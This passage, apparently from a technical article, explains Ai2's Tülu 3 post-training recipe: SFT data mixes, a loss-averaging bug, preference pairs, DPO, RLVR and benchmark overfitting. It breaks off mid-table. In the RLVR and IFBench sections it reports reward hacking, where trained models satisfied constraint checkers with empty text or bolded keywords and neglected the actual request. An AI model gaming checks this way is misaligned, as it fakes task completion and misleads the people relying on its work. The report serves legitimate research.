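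The 70B model varied much more. Three seeds gave averages of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. That 2.6-point range is wider than any of the drops in the table's "Average" column, so a single ablation at that size could easily have led to the wrong conclusion. The team also tried averaging the weights of models from different seeds, but this did no better than the best single run, so they used that run.

The Tülu 3 team also trained on smaller samples of the mix with the same proportions. The average score kept rising up to the full mix of 939,344 examples, with large gains on GSM8K, but the TruthfulQA score fell as the data grew. The team didn't test a larger mix because it had set aside other prompts for preference tuning, so the experiment doesn't show where the gains would have stopped.

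The choice of base model affected maths scores more than any of these data choices. After training on the same SFT mix, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on MATH and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4. Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, whose base training included extra maths, scored 56.4, slightly above Llama 3.1 70B at 53.7. Removing all the maths data from the mix lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 8 points, while switching to one of the similarly sized Qwen models raised the score by 18 or 25. A good score after post-training can therefore depend heavily on a base model that the post-training team didn't build.

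### The loss, and a fault in averaging it

In SFT, the model is penalised for giving a low probability to the tokens of the example answer. The size of the penalty is called the loss. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give the standard formula, which for an answer of n tokens is:

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

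Here x is the prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer, and p is the probability the model gives each token after reading everything before it. A token that the model gives a probability of 37% adds 1.0 to the loss L, and one that it gives 5% adds 3.0. Training changes the weights to make L smaller. The tokens of the prompt don't count towards L, because the model has to learn to answer questions, not to write them.

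The formula covers one answer, but training uses a batch of many, so developers must choose how to combine their losses. Suppose a batch contains a worked maths solution of 900 tokens with a loss of 1.0 per token, and a chat reply of 100 tokens with a loss of 3.0 per token. If every token counts equally, the average is (900 × 1.0 + 100 × 3.0) / 1,000 = 1.2. If every answer counts equally, it is (1.0 + 3.0) / 2 = 2.0. Counting answers equally gives each token of the short reply nine times as much influence as each token of the long solution.

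Either choice can be defended, but the software was switching between them by accident. A full batch often doesn't fit into a GPU's memory, so the code processes it in pieces and combines the results, a technique called gradient accumulation. Transformers, the widely used library from Hugging Face, averaged the loss over the tokens in each piece, and the training code then averaged those averages. The result was 1.2 when both answers were in the same piece and 2.0 when they were in separate pieces. Splitting a batch across several GPUs caused a similar problem. Two groups with the same data and settings could get different models because one had GPUs with more memory.

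The Tülu 3 team noticed the fault when models trained with their own code did worse than models trained in other setups. They fixed it by summing the losses instead of averaging them, which gives every token the same weight however the batch is split. A sum is much larger than an average, so they had to search for a new learning rate. Weighting tokens equally also generally gave better results on their early mixes.

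The fix changes how to read the proportions of a mix, because if tokens count equally, a dataset with long answers has more influence than its number of examples suggests. Maths, for instance, makes up 36% of the prompts, but its share of the training signal could be quite different.

### Quality against quantity

Ai2 used nearly a million examples, even though LIMA, with a thousand hand-picked ones, had persuaded many people that a small, clean set was enough. Later studies mostly support the need for more than a thousand, but several cast doubt on how carefully a set of a million has to be chosen.

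In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025), Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues tested LIMA directly. They trained more than 1,000 models from 12 base models, using 1,000 examples from each dataset in the main comparison. LIMA's carefully chosen examples brought no substantial gain over random ones from Alpaca or UltraChat. *OpenDataArena* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, compared more than 120 SFT datasets by training the same base models on each in turn. Very small datasets could be efficient for their size, but the gains from them tended to be limited. The best results came from datasets that were large and clean.

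A smaller dataset can still be better if the full set is poor. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) describes a way of choosing examples by how much they help a model with other, difficult tasks when included in its prompt. Training on a tenth of Alpaca-GPT4, chosen this way, gave better results than training on all of it. Alpaca-GPT4 pairs Alpaca's instructions with answers from GPT-4. Such collections contain a lot of repetition and noise, so there is much to gain from removing examples. The study did not test a mix as large as Tülu 3's.

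In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the official Tülu 3 mix with other selections of the same size, 939,000 examples. Some of them had worked on Tülu 3. They drew the examples in several ways from its source datasets, as these were before any downsampling, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on each selection. The official Tülu 3 SFT model averaged 73.3 on their seven tests. Models trained on randomly drawn examples did better, averaging 74.6, or 74.7 when each source contributed equally as far as possible.

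This result weakens the case for spending months adjusting proportions, but by less than it first appears. The random draws came from datasets that the Tülu 3 team had picked by hand, so most of the selection had already happened. The seven tests also left out IFEval, MATH and all safety benchmarks, where the official mix had made some of its largest gains over Tülu 2. The experiment does suggest that, once the sources are good, the exact proportions matter less for general skills than the effort spent tuning them would imply.

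One automatic method, RDS+, beat both, with 76.1. It uses the base model to measure similarity. The researchers run every example in the pool through the model and take a weighted average of its internal activations, which turns each example into a list of numbers. They do the same with some sample questions from the target tests. They then cycle through the sample questions, each time adding the most similar example not yet taken.

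The method depends heavily on those sample questions. When Ivison and colleagues replaced them with questions from Arena Hard, a chat benchmark, the average score fell to 67.3, well below that of a random draw. They also tested automatic methods on the Tülu 2 pool of 5.8 million examples, where most did worse than a balanced random draw, although earlier papers had reported good results for them on small pools. But training on 326,000 examples chosen by RDS+, about 6% of the pool, scored almost as well as training on all of it (50.8 against 50.9), and training on more than a million chosen the same way scored better than the full pool.

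Selecting examples by their individual quality can also damage a mix. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, had Llama 3.3 70B rate the prompts and answers in Tülu 3's mix and in SmolTalk, a comparable mix from Hugging Face. They took a sample of about 100,000 examples from each and kept only the best-rated, some 80,000 in total. The Llama 8B model trained on these did worse on HumanEval, a programming test, and on IFEval than models trained on either unfiltered sample. The filter had removed a disproportionate share of some types of request. Questions seeking information, for example, fell to 12% of the examples, from 25% in Tülu 3's mix and 20% in SmolTalk.

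Putting back 3,000 slightly lower-rated examples from the thinned-out types raised HumanEval from 48.8 to 51.2 and GSM8K from 66.6 to 69.5, but IFEval didn't recover. This gentler filter, applied to the full datasets, produced TuluTalk, which has 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than Tülu 3's mix. TuluTalk averaged 51.6 over 14 benchmarks, compared with 50.3 for Tülu 3's mix and 51.4 for SmolTalk. The lead over SmolTalk is too small to mean much, since Tülu 3 runs with different random seeds differed by 0.3, but the result suggests that Ai2 could have left out some of its data without lowering the average score.

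It is still unclear what makes an individual example good. In *OpenDataArena*, longer answers were the strongest sign of a valuable dataset, particularly in maths and science, but shorter answers were better for code. Harada and colleagues found only a modest link with length. Their best predictor was low perplexity, which means the text is unsurprising to the base model. That fits one of the failures in the Tülu 2 pool, where choosing the most surprising examples gave the second-worst result.

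Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, argue that people use "quality" without defining it. They sorted examples by several simple measures and trained on the low, middle and high groups separately, with about the same number of tokens in each. The most reliable predictor was the answer's share of the whole example. Part of the reason may be that, if the loss counts only answer tokens, a group with short prompts and long answers provides more tokens to learn from within the same total.

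The newest dispute is whether to collect more examples or repeat the same ones. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo 3's 7B base model on long thinking traces, keeping the number of weight updates fixed at 51,200. The model averaged 17% on three sets of hard maths and science questions after a single pass over 51,200 examples, and 39% after 32 passes over 1,600 examples. Much of the difference arose because the model learned to finish its answers. It reached the end in 24% of attempts after one pass and 89% after 32 passes, and an unfinished attempt usually scores zero.

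The same experiments only partly support Ai2's rule of taking answers from the strongest model available. More training on more examples improved the best results when an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had written the traces, but worsened them when the teacher had 0.6 billion parameters. However, traces from the larger teacher that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as correct ones, possibly because they came from harder problems.

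*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which deals with models trained for narrower jobs such as answering support requests, gives the opposite advice about repetition. It recommends adding fresh examples and stopping after about two passes. In one case, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on IFEval fell from 73% after two passes to 34% after eight, while the extra passes did not reliably improve its performance on the job it was being trained for. The two studies measure different things. A model learning the structure of very long solutions may need many passes, while a model that already follows instructions can lose that ability through repetition. Tülu 3's training answers were short by comparison, and it had many skills to keep. Its makers saw no further improvement when they tried more than two passes on the Tülu 2 data.

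## Preference pairs and verifiable rewards in Tülu 3

Tülu 3 adapts the UltraFeedback method to make pairs for preference tuning, using newer models and drawing the pairs differently.

### Making a preference pair

The team made most of the pairs in four steps.

1. They chose a prompt. Some prompts had already been in the SFT mix, and some came from the same datasets but had stayed out of it. Others came from the cleaned copy of UltraFeedback, or were older instructions with a new constraint added.
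2. They picked four models at random from a pool and had each one answer. The 22 outside models in the pool ranged from GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B down to weak ones such as Falcon 7B.
3. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness.
4. They averaged each answer's four ratings. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and they drew the rejected one at random from those with a lower average.

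Honesty here means that an answer's confidence matches its accuracy. Under the guidelines given to GPT-4o, a confident answer that is entirely wrong scores 1, "I don't know" scores 3, and a correct, confident answer scores 5.

Suppose four answers to a prompt have average ratings of 4.75, 4.50, 3.25 and 1.50. The first becomes the chosen answer, and the rejected answer is drawn at random from the other three. If the 4.50 answer is drawn, the difference is so small that another judge might reverse the order. This method produces one pair per prompt, whereas Cui and colleagues made a pair from any two answers with different averages.

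Tülu 3 creates one set of preference pairs by producing the worse answer deliberately, so nobody has to judge which answer is better. GPT-4o takes an instruction from the persona data, such as a request for a soup recipe in exactly three paragraphs, and rewrites it without one of its constraints. A good answer to the rewritten request might have six paragraphs, so it fails the original request and can be used as the rejected answer.

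The final mixes for the two smaller models differ slightly.

| Source of the pairs | Pairs | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| SFT prompts, answers from outside models only | 96,911 | 8B and 70B |
| SFT prompts, one answer from the Tülu SFT model | 19,444 | 8B and 70B |
| Older instructions with an added constraint | 65,530 | 8B and 70B |
| UltraFeedback prompts, cleaned | 41,635 | 8B and 70B |
| WildChat prompts that contain a constraint | 10,792 | 8B and 70B |
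| WildChat prompts already used in SFT | 17,207 | 8B and 70B |
| WildChat prompts not used in SFT | 82,783 | 70B |
| Persona instructions with a constraint removed | 19,890 | 8B |

Prompts with constraints make up about 35% of the 8B mix. In the SFT mix, the instructions written for this skill were only 3%.

### Why the model's own answers help

The second row of the table is on-policy data, in which one answer in each pair came from the model Ai2 was about to train. Using the same prompts, the team got better average scores from pairs that included some of Tülu's own answers than from pairs made only from other models' answers.

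A likely reason is that preference tuning changes the probability of the texts in the pair. If Falcon wrote the rejected answer, training makes the model less likely to write something it would rarely have written anyway. Training on the model's own rejected answer makes it less likely to repeat a mistake it does make, and when its own answer is the better one, training strengthens something it can already do. Only about 7% of the 8B model's pairs were on-policy, so most of the data lacked this advantage.

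### The DPO objective

DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the SFT model it started from, called the reference. For one pair, the loss is:

L = −log σ( β × [ log( π(c | x) / π₀(c | x) ) − log( π(r | x) / π₀(r | x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, c the chosen answer and r the rejected one. π(c | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole chosen answer, and π₀(c | x) is the probability that the reference model gives it. The logarithm of their ratio, or log-ratio, is zero at the start of training, positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if less likely. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how much a given change in log-ratio affects the loss. With a large β, a small move away from the reference model is enough to make the loss low, so the model in training tends to stay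 closer to it.

The formula comes from RLHF, in which developers first train a reward model to score responses, assuming that c beats r with probability σ(score of c − score of r). They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. DPO uses β times the log-ratio as the score, which gives an equivalent objective without a separate reward model.

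Suppose that, partway through training, the model is about 148 times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen answer, and about 1/148 as likely to produce the rejected one. The log-ratios are then +5 and −5. With β = 0.1, the value inside σ is 0.1 × (5 − (−5)) = 1. Since σ(1) is 0.731, the loss is −ln(0.731) = 0.313, down from 0.693 at the start.

A log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so long answers can build up a large one easily. An answer of 500 tokens reaches +5 if each token gains 0.01, while an answer of 50 tokens needs ten times as much per token. Human and model judges also tend to favour longer answers, and a model can learn to write at length instead of learning what made the answers good. Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its answer:

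L = −log σ( (β / |c|) × log( π(c | x) / π₀(c | x) ) − (β / |r|) × log( π(r | x) / π₀(r | x) ) )

|c| and |r| are the two lengths. Take the same log-ratios, with 100 tokens in the chosen answer, 200 in the rejected one and β = 5. The first term is 5/100 × 5 = 0.25, and the second is 5/200 × (−5) = −0.125. Their difference is 0.375, σ(0.375) is 0.593, and the loss is 0.523. This is higher than 0.313, but the two losses use different scales and can't be compared directly. The useful comparison is within the formula, where a change in the log-ratio of the 100-token answer now counts twice as much as the same change for the 200-token answer.

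### Comparing the methods

The team tested several methods on an early SFT model, with UltraFeedback as the training data. SimPO is a variant of DPO that does not use a reference model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. The model generates new answers during training, and a reward model scores them.

| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
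|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before preference tuning | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting model, and only with two of its six settings. The team tried fewer settings for the other methods. The best run made one pass through the data and scored 2.1 points higher than ordinary DPO, which the team tried only with three passes. With three passes and otherwise the same settings, length-normalised DPO scored 53.4, a drop of 3.9 points, which is larger than that lead. The results justify using the winning settings, but they are weak evidence that length normalisation is better in general.

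In a later comparison on the same prompts, PPO performed slightly worse than DPO. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much computing. The team had trained PPO's reward model only once and had not tuned it, so PPO might have done better with more work. They chose DPO for preference tuning because experimenting with it took less computing.

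The best learning rate also depended on the preference data. At 70B, the team compared an earlier preference mix with the final one at two learning rates. The earlier mix scored 72.7 to the final mix's 71.1 at the higher rate, but the final mix scored 74.4 to the earlier mix's 71.2 at the lower rate, so testing only the higher rate would have led the team to reject the mix that produced the best score.

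### More prompts, new prompts and different judges

Adding preference pairs with new prompts improved the scores, but making more pairs from the same prompts did not. The Tülu 3 team expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then 383,000 by pairing its answers in other ways. Training on the largest version gave about the same average score as training on the smallest, and slightly lower scores on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and the reading test DROP.

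Tülu 3 also compared 100,000 prompts used in SFT with unused prompts from the same datasets. The unused prompts gave slightly better results, though the best mix included both kinds.

The choice of judge model made very little difference. Five judges rated the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the team trained a model on each set of ratings. The trained models' average scores were 57.3 with GPT-4o, 57.2 with Llama 3.1 405B, 57.0 with GPT-4 Turbo, 56.9 with GPT-4o mini and 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B. The team chose GPT-4o mainly for convenience and cost, though the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B worked almost as well.

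The answers seem to have mattered more. When the team kept the prompts from three existing datasets but generated new answers and ratings, the new versions performed better than the originals. Ai2's final mix also beat UltraFeedback, by 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 at 70B. The team suspects the gap is wider at 70B because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than the 70B one. For Olmo 3, Ai2 chose the two answers in each pair with a different method, called delta learning.

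### How reliable the labels are

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares Tülu 3's preference data with four other open datasets. The researchers, from the Technical University of Munich and IBM, included some who had built TuluTalk. They trained eight SFT models on each dataset, keeping each model's settings fixed, and tested them on 14 benchmarks. Tülu 3's pairs gave all eight models their highest average score. For example, they raised Llama 3.1 8B's average from 50.1 to 54.0, while UltraFeedback raised it to 51.4.

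The datasets range from fewer than 11,000 pairs in HelpSteer2 to about 273,000 in the Tülu 3 dataset, so this ranking doesn't measure quality alone. Size doesn't fully explain the ranking either, since ORPO, a collection of 44,000 pairs, beat the larger UltraFeedback with the same Llama model. A dataset of code pairs raised that model's HumanEval score from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1.

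The researchers checked the labels by scoring both answers in every pair with a reward model, FsfairX. In four of the five datasets, including Tülu 3's, the chosen answer scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The share was higher in the code dataset, probably because a bug is easier to recognise than a slightly less helpful explanation.

The other 20–30% of labels disagree with FsfairX, but they are not necessarily wrong. FsfairX is a fairly small model based on Llama 3 8B, and its training data included UltraFeedback. Cui and colleagues' reward model matched human choices only 66.8% of the time, so two imperfect judges will often disagree. Many pairs are also close to a tie, as in the example about tides. Any labels that are reversed do harm. In the DPO example above, swapping the two labels raises the loss from 0.313 to 1.313, and training pushes the model back towards the worse answer.

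The Tülu 3 team generated over 66,000 preference pairs with added constraints and used a program to check whether the chosen answers met those constraints. Only about 26,000 did, so in roughly 60% of the pairs even the chosen answer broke the instruction. Yet adding the verified pairs raised IFEval by only one point and slightly lowered the average score, and the final mix used unverified pairs. A pair can still be useful when both answers fail if one fails less badly, and filtering had also removed more than half of the data.

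Djuhera and colleagues found some benefit from filtering in a separate test on HelpSteer3, a newer dataset. Keeping only the pairs where FsfairX agreed with the label raised the Llama model's average by 0.7 points, while keeping only those with a large gap between the two answers' scores lowered it by 1.1 points. Correct labels seem to matter more than a large gap in scores.

They also had Llama 3.3 70B rate the prompts, and found that the chosen answers to better-written prompts tended to have higher rewards. This could mean that vague prompts lead to poor training pairs, but it doesn't by itself show that training on such pairs makes a model worse.

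The researchers combined these measures to build UltraMix, a mixture drawn from all five datasets. They kept pairs whose prompt was rated good or excellent and harder than "very easy", and whose chosen answer FsfairX scored above the rejected one. They then removed duplicate prompts and the pairs whose chosen answers had the lowest rewards, which left about 170,000 pairs. With Llama, this version barely beat Tülu 3's data on average (54.2 to 54.0) and did worse on code, MATH and IFEval. The filters had removed many reasoning tasks and requests for information, much as the quality filter in the SFT study had done.

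Adding 17,000 maths and code pairs and then 3,000 information and reasoning pairs brought the final UltraMix to 190,000 pairs. It is 30% smaller than Tülu 3's dataset, which supplied 81% of its pairs. All eight models scored higher with UltraMix than with Tülu 3's data, by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

The gains are consistent across models, so the improvement is probably real, but the size of some steps is hard to explain. Adding the last 3,000 pairs, under 2% of the mixture, raised Llama's average by 0.7 points. Llama's biggest gain over Tülu 3's data was on TruthfulQA, where its score rose from 56.8 to 63.3. UltraMix draws some pairs from UltraFeedback, so it may contain a few of the TruthfulQA questions that Ai2 had removed. This probably doesn't account for the whole gain, because training on UltraFeedback alone brought the TruthfulQA score only to 50.3. UltraMix also includes pairs from HelpSteer2,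 which Ai2 had rejected over its provenance.

### Rewards that a program can check

RLVR uses a program to check whether an answer is right, so it needs no judge. Other researchers had already trained models this way on maths. The Tülu 3 team named the method, extended it to instructions with constraints and made it the last stage of a general recipe.

The reward is 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The model is trained to maximise this reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a penalty that measures how much its output probabilities differ from those of the DPO model it started from.

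In each round of training, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts and a program checks them. A second network, the value model, estimates the reward. Suppose the estimate for a problem is 6. A correct answer gets 10, which is 4 more than estimated, so PPO makes that answer more likely. A wrong answer gets 0, which is 6 less than estimated, so PPO makes it less likely. PPO also limits how far one update can change the model. An answer that reaches the length limit without an end marker gets −10, which trains the model to finish its answers.

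The 29,946 training prompts were of three types:

- 7,473 school maths problems from the training portion of GSM8K, checked by their final number.
- 7,500 competition problems from the training portion of MATH. The program looks for the final answer in several formats, because models often ignore the requested one.
- 14,973 instructions with a constraint of the kind used in IFEval. Each type of constraint has its own checking function.

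These prompts closely resemble the test questions but don't include any of them. The GSM8K prompts even included the same eight worked examples that Ai2 uses in the test. Better scores on the three benchmarks therefore show that the model improved at these kinds of task in this format, but not that its reasoning improved in general.

The team also tried adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward, but this lowered GSM8K scores and made results noisier overall. Starting the value model from a general reward model helped. Training from the SFT model instead of the DPO model could reach the same rewards, but the model drifted further from its starting point and usually did worse on test questions.

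The program that checks a model's answers tests only what its programmers thought to test. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak (β = 0.01), the model learned to satisfy constraints with meaningless text. Even with β = 0.1, in an example the team considers acceptable, the model was asked to give the length of a pen in five paragraphs and wrote little more than the labels "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5". In most of the experiments, the further a model moved from its starting point, the lower its average score across all tests.

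### Scores after each stage

The table shows results for the smallest and largest Tülu 3 models at each stage of the recipe. The averages cover 12 tests for the 8B model and 10 for the 405B model, so they are comparable only between stages of the same model.

| Test | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 8B RLVR | 405B SFT | 405B DPO | 405B RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
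| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |

The 8B model's SFT average is 60.6 in this comparison but 60.1 in the data experiments, because its MMLU and BigBench-Hard scores are higher here.

Preference tuning produced 4.1 of the 4.5 points that the 8B model gained after SFT. More than two fifths of those 4.1 points came from AlpacaEval, the chat test. One OpenAI model judges AlpacaEval and another rated the training pairs, so some of the AlpacaEval gain may reflect similar preferences in the two models. The 10.5-point rise on MATH doesn't have this problem because its answers are either right or wrong.

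RLVR raised the 8B model's scores on all three target benchmarks, but its average rose by only 0.4 because it did worse on TruthfulQA, MMLU and the safety tests. The full RLVR run took 520 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for preference tuning. The team chose which checkpoint to release by its MATH and IFEval scores, so those two gains look slightly larger than they would on fresh questions. Some other runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K or 84.8 on IFEval but scored lower on other benchmarks.

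At 70B, the average stayed at 76.2 and GSM8K at 93.5, while MATH rose from 62.3 to 63.0. The model changed little from its starting point during RLVR, probably because of its low learning rate. A higher rate had made early runs unstable.

Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) reports that RLVR improved MATH scores more at 405B than at the smaller sizes, and compares this with similar findings for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The 405B model gained 7.4 points, against 1.7 at 8B and 0.7 at 70B. But preference tuning had just lowered the 405B model's score by 3.5 points, so nearly half of the gain made up for that loss.

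The training data also differed. Ai2 trained the largest model on MATH alone, because the model was already close to the ceiling on GSM8K and the IFEval prompts had not helped much in early runs. The smaller models had trained on all three tasks. The larger gain may therefore come from the narrower data as well as from the model's size. Ai2 suggests that larger models are better suited to complex tasks that need specialised data, but it did not test this by training every size on the same mix.

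The run used 256 GPUs and stopped after 75 updates because Ai2 ran out of computing time. The MATH score had risen by more than 5 points after the first 25 updates and was still improving when the run stopped. To save computing, Ai2 used a value model with only 8 billion parameters, and it suggested trying algorithms that don't need a value model. Ai2 later built a new reinforcement learning system, OlmoRL, for Olmo 3.

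### Methods that Ai2 dropped

The Tülu 3 team also reported some attempts that failed, including online DPO, which makes new preference pairs during training. The current model writes two answers, a reward model picks the better one, and DPO trains on the resulting pair. In principle, this keeps all the data on-policy. However, a long run on maths problems brought little or no improvement on GSM8K and lowered the MATH score. The team tried several settings but did not study the method in depth.

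In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to each SFT prompt, a judge model picks the best, and the team repeats the earlier training stages with those answers. The gains were too small to justify the computation. Publicly available judges often failed to pick the best answer, and the method worked much better when the original SFT answer was among the candidates.

Preference pairs built from the persona maths and coding problems also did not improve the skills they were meant for, and they slightly lowered the average score. Of the three sets of persona pairs, only the one for instructions with constraints helped. The team included it in the 8B mix for its effect on IFEval, although a comparable mix without it scored slightly higher on average (62.3 against 62.0).

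## Choosing the tests that steer a recipe

Developers try many datasets and keep the ones that raise their test scores, so the tests they choose determine much of what goes into the data. For example, Tülu 3's persona data improved little besides the IFEval score, so a team that didn't run IFEval would have had little reason to include it.

The weighting of the tests matters too. The Tülu 3 team gave all 12 tests equal weight in the average. Two of them, HumanEval and HumanEval+, use the same programming problems, so any improvement on those problems counted twice. No test covered languages other than English, so the average couldn't show whether the 100,000 multilingual prompts from Aya were useful. The team must have kept them for other reasons.

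### Development tests and unseen tests

If a team makes hundreds of choices by looking at the same 12 scores, some of those choices will improve the scores more than the skills the tests are meant to measure, which is a form of overfitting. To measure this overfitting, the Tülu 3 team divided their tests into two groups. They used the development tests to make choices and did not look at scores on the unseen tests while they were developing the models.

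| Skill | Development tests | Unseen tests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
| Reasoning | BigBench-Hard, DROP | AGIEval English |
| Maths | MATH, GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Coding | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
| Instruction following and chat | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD, HREF |
| Safety | Average of six tests | None |

The unseen tests are also worded differently. Ai2 designed their format separately, replacing a series of worked examples with clear instructions of the kind a user might write. Format alone can change a score greatly. In Ai2's trials of both styles on older models, Gemma 2 9B scored 18.0 on DeepMind Mathematics with worked examples and 45.9 with instructions. A low score on an unseen test is therefore weak evidence of overfitting, and comparing how much each score changed during post-training is more informative.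 The table shows the change in points from the SFT model to the final model, for one pair of tests per skill.

| Development test → unseen test | 8B development | 8B unseen | 70B development | 70B unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU → GPQA | +2.3 | +3.8 | +4.2 | +4.7 |
| BigBench-Hard → AGIEval | −1.9 | +3.1 | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| MATH → DeepMind Mathematics | +12.2 | +3.1 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
| HumanEval → BigCodeBench | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.5 | +9.4 |
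| IFEval → IFEval-OOD | +9.6 | +6.7 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Average | +3.9 | +2.5 | +2.6 | +3.4 |

On average the unseen scores rose about as much as the development scores, so most of the team's decisions seem to have been sound. Maths is the clear exception. At 70B, preference tuning and RLVR raised the score on MATH, a development test, by 9.3 points but barely raised the score on DeepMind Mathematics, an unseen one. The team think this happened mainly because the models had learned to write in LaTeX, the typesetting notation that MATH often requires, even when the question asked for plain notation. This habit disrupted the models' working and sometimes prevented the scoring program from finding the answer.

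The coding results are harder to interpret. The team write that the later stages improved coding on the unseen test, BigCodeBench's hard subset, but only the 70B model improved. The 8B model got worse, though only by about six of the subset's 148 tasks.

A test no longer counts as unseen once developers use it to guide their decisions. Ai2 later added GPQA and AGIEval to the tests it used while developing Olmo 3. For Olmo 3's training on long documents, it used the RULER benchmark to guide decisions and again held out one test, HELMET.

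### IFEval and its 25 constraint types

IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints drawn from its 25 templates. Ai2 used the same templates to make training prompts for all three stages of Tülu 3.

A model can practise IFEval's 25 instruction templates without training on any of the test prompts. For example, it might train on writing a soup recipe in exactly three paragraphs and then be tested on writing a cover letter in exactly four. This isn't contamination in the narrow sense, but people read an IFEval score as a measure of how well a model follows precise instructions in general, and practice on 25 templates may not teach that.

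The Tülu 3 team built IFEval-OOD ("out of distribution") to check whether models overfit to IFEval. It has 52 new constraints, most of them attached to real user prompts from WildChat that the team had not trained on. One requires an emoji at the end of every sentence, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4 on IFEval and 24.3 on the new test, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 80.6 and 26.1. The team concluded that models generally do overfit to IFEval.

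Those gaps could also mean that the new constraints are harder, and most people would fail the alphabet one. The ablations are better evidence because they compare models on the same test. Without the persona data, the 8B SFT model did far worse on IFEval, but its IFEval-OOD score rose slightly, from 17.6 to 18.0. The nearly 30,000 practice instructions had apparently taught the model to handle the 25 templates without helping it with others. The maths data did transfer, since removing it lowered the DeepMind Mathematics score by 9.0 points, slightly more than the MATH score, although the team had never used DeepMind Mathematics to choose data.

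### IFBench and what practice can teach

A larger test, IFBench, followed in July 2025. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 300 prompts and 58 constraint types that are not in IFEval. A typical constraint asks for a response with two statements for every question. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. The researchers, several of whom had worked on Tülu 3, also wrote 29 separate constraint types for training, called IFTrain.

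They then continued training the 8B Tülu 3 model from its DPO stage, using RLVR on constraints from both IFTrain and IFEval. The last row of the table shows a variant described below.

| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Released model | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| DPO, then RLVR on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
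| The same with a reward model added | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The 19-point rise on IFBench was on constraint types the model had not practised, so the training did transfer. Variety in the training prompts seems to have been the reason. Prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than prompts with up to three, even though neither test uses more than three per prompt. Training on more of IFEval's own templates raised IFEval scores but made less difference to IFBench scores. The numbers in the templates also mattered. Models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on the tested range, while models trained on a wider range that included it did at least as well.

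Scores in the AlpacaEval column fell after the constraint training. As in some of Tülu 3's RLVR runs, the model learned to satisfy the checking program while neglecting the task. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a prompt about what price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit. The answer also had to include 972 words, six highlighted sections and certain keywords, including "shoulder" and "interview". The model only repeated the keywords in bold, with no calculation. When GPT-4.1 judged how well answers dealt with the request itself, it preferred those from before the constraint training.

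To counter this, the researchers added a general reward model. An answer that met its constraints got a bonus if the reward model scored it above a threshold, and a deduction if not. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score. The researchers call the loss in instruction following slight, which is fair for IFEval but not for IFBench, where the score fell from 44.6 to 30 and lost most of its gain. The two runs also differed in other settings, so the reward model may not account for the whole drop.

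Olmo 3 repeated the experiment on a larger scale. About 30,000 of the roughly 105,000 prompts in Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning data include up to five constraints, which Ettinger and colleagues sampled from IFEval and from IFBench's training set. Olmo 3.1 came from continuing the same run from 750 steps to 2,300.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
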